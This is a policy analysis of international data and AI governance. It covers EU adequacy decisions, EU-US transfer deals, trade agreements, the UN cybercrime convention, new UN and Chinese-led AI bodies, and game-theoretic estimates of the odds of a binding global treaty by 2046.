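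Rijo (2026) sets out the procedure in *Explaining data adequacy*. The Commission examines the country's laws, including the rules on government access to data, and checks that the country has an independent regulator. It publishes a draft, and the EU's data protection authorities give a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw one if protection gets worse. The final decision on Brazil came in January 2026, less than five months after the request for an opinion in September 2025.

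By September 2026 the Commission had approved 16 countries and territories, plus the European Patent Organisation. The approved countries include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and the US, but not China or India. Some approvals are narrow. The American one, for example, covers only companies that sign up to a scheme.

Many more countries have copied EU data law than have won EU approval. CEPA, a think tank that tracks the GDPR's spread, attributes the copying partly to shared concerns about privacy and partly to the wish to keep data flowing with Europe. Trade talks can add pressure. Duball notes in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* that Brazil's approval was part of a wider trade partnership.

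The Commission makes each adequacy decision alone rather than by treaty, although Japan and Brazil have recognised the EU in return. Each decision also connects a country only to the EU. If all 16 wanted similar links with one another, they would need 120 further arrangements, one for each pair, as with the early telegraph agreements. In March 2024 the Commission invited ministers and regulators from 15 approved countries and territories to discuss using the network more fully, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

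A common treaty would be a natural next step for this group, but it might not reach level 3. Only 12 of the 16 are sovereign states; the others are Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands. If the EU's ratification counted once, the treaty would be seven states short of level 3 unless EU members also ratified it in their own names.

### Three deals between the EU and the US

The EU and the US trade heavily with each other and are mostly allies, but they have struggled to keep a legal basis for sending personal data across the Atlantic.

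| Arrangement | Approved | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 | October 2015 | 15 years |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | July 2020 | 4 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | Still in force | 3 years and 5 months so far |

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two frameworks for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States in the Schrems cases, named after Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In the second case, the court found that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans could not adequately challenge them. President Biden responded in October 2022 with an order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The European Commission then approved the current framework. American companies join by promising to follow its privacy principles, and they must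 renew the promise every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, can punish companies that break it.

More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the first legal challenge to the framework, brought by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament (Armangau, 2025, *EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

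The US Supreme Court posed a more serious threat to the framework on 29 June 2026, when it upheld President Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, from Schrems's organisation noyb, counts 259 times that the Commission relied on the FTC's independence in approving the framework. Schrems was drafting a new case in August.

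American and EU officials reply that the FTC can still punish companies that break their promises, and that most complaints are settled before they reach it. The Commission's representative adds that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, whereas the earlier deals were struck down largely over government surveillance. These are reasonable points about how the system works in practice, but the Court of Justice may care more about whether EU law accepts a regulator whose members the president can dismiss at will. The surveillance court is vulnerable too, because it depends on a presidential order that any president could revoke.

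Both earlier deals failed. Two cases are too few for a base rate, but the present framework is unlikely to survive unchanged until 2046. The two sides are equally unlikely to give up, since they replaced the first deal within nine months and the second within three years. During the gaps, companies could fall back on standard contracts approved by the Commission, which the GDPR allows. After the second ruling, more than 5,000 American companies had to assess their transfers case by case, which was expensive, but the transfers continued. Because data can still move without a treaty, governments are under little pressure to agree on one and can go without it for a long time.

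### Routes that do not depend on Brussels

The US has promoted a system that approves companies instead of countries. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) launched in 2011, an approved certifier checks a company's privacy practices against a common set of requirements. National regulators can act if the company breaks its commitments. In April 2022 the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan founded the Global CBPR Forum to extend the system beyond APEC. Participating countries can keep different privacy laws, but certification does not satisfy the GDPR. China is not a member of the forum, and Taiwan's membership would make joining politically awkward for Beijing.

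Japan tried to bring the different systems together. In January 2019 its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the phrase in Osaka that June. Since the US, China and the EU all belong to the G20, the endorsement is arguably another case of level 2. The leaders agreed easily because nobody had defined "trust". When Abe sought support at the same summit for a declaration on digital trade rules, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused, although the text mentioned data governance only vaguely.

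The phrase has led to some practical work at the OECD. In December 2022 its members and the EU adopted a declaration on safeguards for when governments obtain personal data from companies. It deals with the issue that ended Privacy Shield, but it is not binding and China is not part of it.

Trade agreements have produced binding rules. Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Data Governance for Development*, list three prominent examples:

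- The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in force since 2018, requires its members to let companies transfer data for business and forbids them to demand local storage. A member can make an exception for a legitimate public purpose if it restricts no more than necessary.
- The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, has similar rules but no such exception to its ban on local storage requirements.
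- The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, deals only with digital matters and leaves room for other countries to join.

China accepted weaker rules in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 15-country Asian and Pacific trade agreement in force since 2022. Each government can decide for itself whether its security requires a restriction on data, and the other members cannot take disputes over the digital chapter to arbitration. China has also applied to join the CPTPP, whose members would have to decide whether China's data-transfer rules are compatible with theirs. Even if the CPTPP grew to 20 members, it would not count towards level 3, because it took effect before December 2026.

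### What the WTO talks left out

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offered the best chance of putting such rules into one large agreement. Talks on electronic commerce began in 2019, and by early 2021 they included 86 members, among them the US, China and the EU. The US wanted strong guarantees for data flows and a ban on requirements to store data locally. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for both proposals and for a third that would have limited governments' access to companies' source code. The Biden administration said it needed room to regulate technology companies at home, although an earlier Democratic administration had negotiated the first version of the Trans-Pacific agreement.

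In July 2024 the organisers published a text without any of the three. It covers topics such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and customs duties on digital transmissions. Most participants, including China and the EU, supported it, but the US did not. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, and India has opposed agreements of this kind that include only some members.

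The reduced text still matters for the forecast because it obliges members to have a legal framework for protecting personal data. If 20 states from more than one continent brought it into force after December 2026, it would meet level 3 on a strict reading. Most of those states already have such a law, so the treaty would change little.

### A UN treaty on electronic evidence

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a stronger candidate for level 3. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud. They must also let their police order companies to preserve and hand over stored data, and must help other parties obtain electronic evidence of serious crimes. These duties concern who may obtain data and share it across borders, so they are data governance even though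 the treaty's main purpose is law enforcement.

Seventy-one states and the EU signed the UN cybercrime convention at the ceremony, according to the United Nations. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, but the treaty had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. China and Russia have signed. The US has not, and the State Department told The Record when the treaty opened that it was still reviewing the text. The US already belongs to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention.

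The three countries that have ratified the treaty, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all attached conditions, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. None accepts the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejects three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, also intends to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

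States may find it hard to agree on how to develop the UN Cybercrime Convention. In January 2026 they failed to settle how companies and campaign groups could take part in the treaty's meetings, and some governments already want to extend it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI and a broader Russian draft that includes "extremism". The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone adds offences. If Russia and China push too hard for additions, some Western signatories may not ratify the treaty.

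Even so, the treaty will probably enter into force well before 2046. Three ratifications in just over thirteen months is a slow start, but at that pace the required fortieth would come around 2040. Similar UN treaties have moved faster after their first year. The convention against organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took effect less than three years after it opened for signature in December 2000. The convention against corruption needed 30 and took two years.

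The cybercrime treaty would then satisfy level 3 as the table words it, but many readers would not consider a treaty on police evidence a global system for governing data. It therefore makes sense to give two probabilities for level 3, one with the treaty and one without it. The distinction matters less for level 4, because the US would have to join.

### Similar laws, separate blocs

Countries with similar privacy laws increasingly differ on data transfers, as counts of data localisation measures show. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. The OECD counted 92 measures in 39 countries in 2021 and 100 in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of the 2023 measures both required local storage and restricted transfers. The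 totals differ because the two organisations define localisation differently, and some of the growth in the Foundation's count may come from better searching. Both counts rose while dozens of countries were also passing privacy laws.

These counts are several years old, and they miss changes in both directions. After its 2024 relaxation, China introduced certification rules that took effect in January 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The same guide describes a tightening in the US, where a law now limits what data brokers can sell to designated foreign adversaries. Separately, the Justice Department issued a rule on bulk sensitive data in January 2025 (Shepherd, Price and colleagues, 2025, *US imposes restrictions on certain transactions involving sensitive personal data*). Neither US measure necessarily requires local storage, so a count of localisation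 laws could miss both.

Bovarini and colleagues conclude that the world is forming three digital blocs around the EU, the US and China, and they expect some fragmentation to last. The record only partly supports this, because the first two blocs overlap. Four of the seven founders of the Global CBPR Forum (the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea) also have EU adequacy decisions. China's bloc is more clearly separate. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it.

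China has responded by proposing its own rules and bodies, including a World Data Organization, while a UN working group on data governance looks for common principles. The other two blocs overlap enough that a sizeable treaty on certificates or transfers is plausible without China. A treaty that included all three powers would probably need a security exception as broad as the one in the Asian trade agreement.

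## International bodies for data and AI created since 2024

Since September 2024, the UN has set up three bodies on data or AI, Chinese sponsors have launched two organisations, and the Council of Europe has opened a treaty for signature. Most of this activity falls under levels 1 and 2 of the outcome scale, where states talk or accept non-binding principles. The table also includes a UN body on cybersecurity because states reached agreement on that subject after years of disputes similar to those they now have over AI.

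| Body or text | Date | Who takes part | Legal force | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | All UN members | Not binding | 2 |
| Working group on data governance | 2025 | 27 states, 27 non-state members | None; reports to the General Assembly | Could strengthen 2 |
| Scientific panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts | None; gives advice | None by itself |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session 2026 | Open to all UN members | None | 1 |
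| World Data Organization | March 2026 | Non-governmental | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 signatories | A treaty that founds an organisation | 3, if it imposes duties on governing AI |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Signed by the EU and 20 states | Binding once in force | 3, with enough parties |
| UN cybersecurity mechanism | Agreed in 2025 | Open to all UN members | None | 1, if cybersecurity counts |

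An event should change a forecast only if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a forecaster gives level 4 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If an event is one and a half times as likely in a world that will reach level 4 as in a world that won't, the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. New discussion forums should barely change the estimate, because governments create them whether or not a treaty will follow. The Internet Governance Forum, the compromise reached at the Tunis summit, first met in 2006 and has produced no treaty in twenty years.

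### The Global Digital Compact and its review

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Two of its five objectives concern data governance and AI, and most of the specific commitments are due by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. The commitment on cross-border data is weak because members promise only to advance consultations on making trusted transfers easier. A government could meet it by attending the consultations, even if it blocked every transfer.

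Even so, Russia proposed a late amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The US, China and the EU's members all let the Pact pass, which is the basis for arguing that the Compact reaches level 2.

The Assembly will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If the review only repeats the wording of 2024, forecasts should not change. If all three powers made a specific commitment, such as recognising one another's transfer contracts, that would justify a clearly higher probability for level 4, because each would have to change its own practice to keep it. If one of the three rejected the text, level 2 would still stand, but level 4 would look less likely.

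### A working group that lowered its sights

The Compact also called for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to form a working group on data governance. The group's 27 state members include the US, China, India, Brazil and six EU countries. Another 27 members come from business, civil society, universities and the technical community. Russia is not a member, though any UN state may observe.

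The group's task shrank before its main work began. In March 2025, the CSTD (2025) secretariat drafted terms of reference under which the group would produce "detailed proposals for interoperability and equitable benefit-sharing" and recommend practical ways to move data across borders. At their first meeting, in May, members set that draft aside and started again. The US argued that data governance is a national matter, so the group should share information and help countries build expertise rather than write universal principles. It also opposed a reference to the UN's development goals, while Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and others wanted to keep the reference.

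Members of the CSTD Working Group on Data Governance settled the argument by leaving detail out of its *Terms of Reference* (2025). The terms, adopted in July, commit the group to a progress report and refer to the Compact for everything else.

Members also had to decide how to record disagreement. Many wanted the report to describe views that had not won consensus. The US wanted to require consensus for everything published, including summaries of dissent, which would have let any member block a summary showing that it stood alone. Under the compromise, the chair writes a note on each unresolved issue that presents the competing views without calling any of them the majority view.

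The work has run behind schedule. The group planned its sixth meeting for April 2026 but held it on 18–19 June, with a first full draft of the report on the agenda, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) lists a session on 8–9 September, with the report still in preparation. The report is due at the General Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027. After seven meetings, the group's firm agreements were about procedure and its four subjects: principles, interoperability, sharing the benefits of data, and cross-border flows.

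A short list of shared principles still seems achievable. The secretariat compared existing frameworks in June 2025 and found that many mention consent, transparency, accountability and human rights. Uniform rules have much less support, even among people who want more international cooperation. In its brief for the group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (Data4SDGs) calls for common technical standards but warns that uniform rules on data flows could deepen existing inequalities.

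If the US and China both accept a list of principles, level 2 on data becomes more likely, and level 4 very slightly more likely. The chair's notes may be more informative than the list. If cross-border transfers appear in a note instead of the list because members could not agree even on general language, a treaty on transfers that includes all three powers is probably a long way off.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

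In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two linked bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence on AI's effects and risks to inform policy, but it cannot prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss that evidence.

AP (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against. No EU member did, so the US split from its closest allies. More than 70 of the Assembly's 193 members abstained or did not vote, so support was less broad than the ratio suggests.

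Unlike the scientific reviews under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the AI panel has no treaty to inform. It could still shorten a later negotiation by settling some questions of fact, which slightly raises the probability of levels 3 and 4. American opposition to a body that makes no rules lowers the probability of level 4. That opposition should get less weight in a twenty-year forecast, because the US will hold five presidential elections before December 2046.

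The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a summary by its co-chairs that governments did not have to accept. The Center on International Cooperation observes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

In the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations talked about AI, up from five four years earlier, so lack of interest is no longer the obstacle. More delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) attributes these figures to the Assembly's president. This attention makes it more likely that somebody will propose a treaty, but it is poor evidence that the proposal will succeed. The cloning talks produced no ban even though nearly every government wanted one.

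### The vote of November 2026

In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI without a vote. The US led the first, in March. In July, China led the second, on narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, with US support, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

That consensus had gone two years later, when the Assembly's Second Committee, in which every UN member can vote on economic and development texts, approved a Russian draft on the panel and the dialogue. The vote on 24 November 2026 was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes the count from the UN's press release of 25 November and gives that day as the date of the vote. But the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) had reported the result before midnight New York time on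 the 24th. Russian reports give 42 abstentions instead of 47.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The same states vote in the committee and the Assembly, so a very different result is unlikely.

The draft would affirm the UN's central role in discussions of civilian AI and support the two new bodies. It also calls for technology transfer to poorer countries and for stronger "digital sovereignty", roughly a state's control over its own digital systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Some of its wording was uncontroversial, such as the call to protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of March 2024 contains much the same idea, according to Global Issues' *General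 Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The opponents gave several reasons:

- The US said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that some delegations had complained about its emphasis on open-source AI.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. It probably meant the Compact's review.
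- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus.

Chumakov replied that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and was not creating a parallel process. He said the Western states used procedure as a pretext, and that some of them disliked the draft's priority for developing countries and its concern that a few companies and states control the technology. Cuba did not attack anyone's motives and argued for a yes vote on the grounds that developing countries need a say in the rules as well as access to the systems. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue.

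The US often votes against UN texts, so its opposition here is weak evidence of its position on AI. The committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by recorded vote, and the US voted against one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. In 2025, the United Nations recorded the US as the only state to vote against a technical update on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

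The EU's position is better evidence. The committee passed a trade text by 134 to 3, but the EU, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Norway all joined the US in opposing the AI draft. None of those five had opposed the scientific panel in February, so they evidently accept UN work on AI but not Russia's version of it.

The vote matters very little for level 3, because nobody proposed a treaty and any 20 willing states could write one elsewhere. It makes a consensus at the Compact's 2027 review less likely and is slight evidence against level 4. If such a split is 0.8 times as likely in a world that will reach level 4 as in one that won't, a 10% estimate for level 4 should fall to about 8%.

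### Seven years from a split vote to consensus on cybersecurity

In July 2025 a UN working group open to all states agreed by consensus to create a permanent body on cybersecurity, usually called the Global Mechanism. The US, China, Russia and the EU's members all accepted it. That autumn Russia backed a resolution from Singapore that endorsed the decision.

The new body held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting on 20–24 July, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. States adopted the agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. They discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, help for countries with little expertise, and a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. The directory is a modest tool, but rival states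 have a reason to use it.

Cybersecurity was once at least as divisive as AI is now. In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups on it, one proposed by Russia (approved by 119 votes to 46) and one by the US (138 to 12). Both groups reported in 2021, and their conclusions were similar enough for states to continue in a single group. After four more years, in 2025, states agreed on a permanent one. The 2018 votes were therefore not reliable evidence of a lasting split.

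Differences in procedure and prior agreement help explain the two results. The cybersecurity group worked by consensus, so no government had to fear being outvoted, and its members were mostly building on voluntary norms they had accepted in 2015. The Russian AI draft went to a majority vote in the first year of the panel and the dialogue, before members had agreed on what either should achieve.

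The consensus on cybersecurity is also narrow. Russia said in 2025 that the new body should consider legally binding agreements, whereas Western governments have generally preferred to apply existing law. Russia first brought the subject to the UN in 1998, and 28 years later states have a permanent forum and voluntary norms, the equivalents of levels 1 and 2, but no general treaty on how governments may behave in cyberspace. This history supports forecasts that talks on AI will continue, but it is evidence against those talks producing binding limits by 2046.

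### Two organisations from China

The World Data Organization opened in Beijing in March 2026. It is non-governmental, although its name resembles the World Trade Organization's. States do not join it by treaty, and it cannot place legal duties on them, so it reaches none of the five levels. It could still matter if companies adopted its technical standards, as networks adopted the internet's protocols without waiting for governments.

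Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, had proposed a body with the same name in 2019. In his version, the US, Europe, Japan and other like-minded countries would agree on rules for data, privacy and AI, and access to their combined market would give other countries, including China, a reason to accept those rules later. Bremmer's organisation could have met level 3 with 20 members and a binding charter, and level 4 if China had eventually joined. The Beijing body has the same name but no member governments and no market access to offer, so its creation should hardly change a forecast for any level.

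The World AI Cooperation Organization is a more serious candidate for level 3 because its founding agreement is a treaty between states. However, its published aims are still too general to count as duties on how members govern AI. The ceremony in July 2026 showed that China can gather a sizeable group to support an institution. A first rule that members must write into their own law would be much stronger evidence.

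When China's resolution passed in 2024, Ambassador Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI. He also warned that American limits on investment in Chinese AI could split the world's standards. Two years later, China founded an organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN, that includes neither the US nor any EU country. This is compatible with Fu's view of the UN if the new body mainly provides training and equipment to poorer countries. If it begins to write its own standards, it will add to the division Fu warned about.

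Some of the founding states also have ties to European institutions. Brazil signed in July 2026, six months after the EU approved Brazil's data protection law for data transfers. Serbia, another founder, belongs to the Council of Europe. For governments like these, joining a Chinese-led organisation evidently does not mean leaving the European system.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's treaty is further along than any other binding agreement specifically on AI, although only the EU has ratified it and it needs five ratifications to take effect. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and assess risks before and during a system's use.

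These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's rules directly or address the risks by other measures. This flexibility let the EU, which has a detailed AI law, and the US, which has no general one, sign the same text. The treaty could therefore gain many parties without making their laws much more alike.

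The Council's first data protection treaty, Convention 108, took four years and eight months to receive five ratifications and enter into force. At the same pace, the AI treaty would take effect in mid-2029. A fifth ratification well before then would be a reason to raise the estimate for level 3, though five parties would still be far short of 20.

The number of possible members matters more. Of the Council's 46 member states, 27 belong to the EU and can rely on its ratification. The other 19 can join without an invitation, as can the 11 states from outside the Council that took part in the negotiations, including the US, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Australia. Because the scoring rule counts the EU once, level 3 would require 19 of these 30 states as well as the EU, unless EU members ratified separately or countries from elsewhere joined.

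Once the treaty is in force, the Council can invite a state that did not help negotiate it, such as China, only if all existing parties consent. The treaty could therefore plausibly lead to level 3 but is very unlikely to lead to level 4, which would require China to want to join, every party to agree, and the US to ratify.

### When new bodies are a sign of fragmentation

A new organisation gives states another place to reach agreement, which can make level 3 more likely, but it also gives them an alternative to agreeing with their rivals, which can make level 4 less likely. A new body is therefore not necessarily progress towards both levels. The earlier invented figures were a 50% chance of level 3 and a 20% chance that the three powers then join, which gave 10% for level 4. With separate Western and Chinese-led treaties in progress, either could reach 20 parties, so the chance of level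 3 might rise to 60%. If each power became comfortable in its own organisation, the chance that all three then share a treaty might fall to 15%, which would lower the chance of level 4 to 9%.

Fragmentation also means that governments need diplomats, experts and travel money for each new body. Zambia's abstention illustrates that many do not have enough of these for even one annual dialogue. Poorer states may choose the organisation that pays for their attendance and then adopt its standards, whatever they think of the politics.

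Rival bodies can merge. Europe's two telegraph unions became a single convention in 1865, ten years after the second was founded, and the UN's two cybersecurity groups were replaced by one in less time. In both cases the rivals had adopted similar rules before they joined. The content of the new AI agreements is therefore a better guide to whether they will merge than their number. Companies and middle-sized states will have a strong interest in linking the two systems if a risk assessment that satisfies the Council of Europe's treaty is also acceptable to the Shanghai organisation. But if one organisation requires what the other forbids, every new member will make a later merger harder. Serbia could be an early test, since it has signed the Shanghai agreement and is also entitled to join the European treaty.

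## Obstacles to a global system and what could remove them

Six obstacles make a binding global system for data and AI hard to establish: rivalry between the US and China, states' sovereignty and security claims over data, a few firms' control of the technology, the difficulty of verification, the slow pace of treaty-making compared with AI development, and disputes over who benefits. The rivalry alone can prevent level 4, but it can't prevent level 3 because 20 other states can reach that level without either country.

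### What each state gains by agreeing

Suppose two states, West and East, must each choose a standard contract for sending customer data abroad. West designed contract A and East designed contract B. Each cell shows West's points first and East's second.

| | East uses form A | East uses form B |
|---|---|---|
| **West uses form A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **West uses form B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each state prefers its own form, but both would rather share the other's than have none in common. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors.

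Rivalry can prevent agreement even in this case. If each state subtracts half of the other's points from its own because it fears a stronger rival, West values form A at 3 − 1 = 2 and East values it at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so both still gain. If each subtracts all of the other's points, East values form A at 2 − 3 = −1 and would prefer no common form.

In the restraint problem, the two states choose whether to hold back or press ahead with military AI.

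| | East holds back | East presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **West holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **West presses ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a treaty, both sides press ahead and get 1 point each. If they sign a treaty, inspectors catch 60% of violators, and a violator loses 2 points when caught, then pressing ahead carries an expected penalty of 1.2 points.

| | East holds back | East presses ahead |
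|---|---|---|
| **West holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.8 |
| **West presses ahead** | 2.8, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Both states now do better by holding back. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If violators lose 5 points, inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one in five. But if the penalty is only 0.8 points, even certain detection won't deter them, because a violator still comes out 0.2 points ahead. Other countries can hurt a small state by cutting off its trade or data, but they have few penalties that would hurt the US or China much.

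The payoffs in the second table also depend on somebody punishing the states when both cheat. If nobody does, each gets 1 point when both cheat. Holding back is then the better choice only for a state that expects the other to hold back too, so trust matters as much as inspection.

Shared danger can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose there is no treaty, but each state that presses ahead adds a 3% chance of an accident that would cost both states 50 points. The expected loss of 1.5 points is enough to make both hold back. At 1%, the expected loss is only half a point and both press ahead; the turning point is 2%. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, so two well-informed governments could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether to hold back.

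### Rivalry between the US and China

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Talks on AI have grown out of talks on trade. China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue at a round of trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

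At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up the channel for AI incidents. Their published statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The agreement on the channel is therefore better documented than the later understanding on military AI, which rests on Treasury Secretary Bessent's account. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

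Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

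Trump and Xi disagreed in Shenzhen about broader cooperation. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi risks little by taking this position while Trump refuses, so his statement is weak evidence that China would accept inspection.

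A new US rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same computing power from data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop companies avoiding existing restrictions through third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

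The rule is strong evidence of rivalry, because the US is giving up some of its companies' sales to deny computing power to Chinese ones. In the terms of the first table, the US is subtracting a large share of China's gains from its own. The Treasury helped to write the rule, and its secretary, Bessent, speaks for the US on the AI talks. AsiaOne reported him as saying that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own supply. If China succeeds, the US will have less to offer in exchange for restraint.

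In 2026, rivalry between the US and China is very strong where an agreement would affect who leads in AI, and weaker where both only want to avoid an accident. The Cold War had the same pattern. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer, while both kept building more missiles. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so American interest in limits on military AI has outlasted a change of president.

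### Sovereignty and security claims over data

A government that regards its citizens' data as a security asset will be reluctant to promise that the data can leave the country. *Building better global data governance* (Kuzio, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2022) identifies another motive, the fear of losing a competitive edge in the market for data. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two motives apart because a government can claim a security threat and keep the evidence secret.

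This obstacle has grown now that the US also restricts some data transfers on security grounds. In the UN committee vote of November 2026, 79 states backed a text calling for more "digital sovereignty".

Aviation negotiators overcame a similar dispute by recognising each state's control of its airspace before they wrote common rules. For security data, a closer precedent is a 2010 agreement that lets the US Treasury obtain records of bank transfers from SWIFT to trace terrorist financing. The European Parliament rejected an earlier version that February and approved a revised one in July. The revised version allows an overseer appointed by the European Commission to review the Treasury's searches and block those that break the rules. So a government will sometimes let a foreign official oversee its security work, at least when the official represents an ally.

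### Control by a few firms

Treaties bind states, but a few companies decide which advanced AI systems exist and when the public can use them. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) considers this the greatest barrier to coordinated action. The essay reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who describes AI governance as a growing set of overlapping institutions and offers ways to choose between designs. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI governance, objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining who has both the power and a reason to do it.

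One of Chesterman's examples is the Global Digital Compact, in which governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law by 2030 but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

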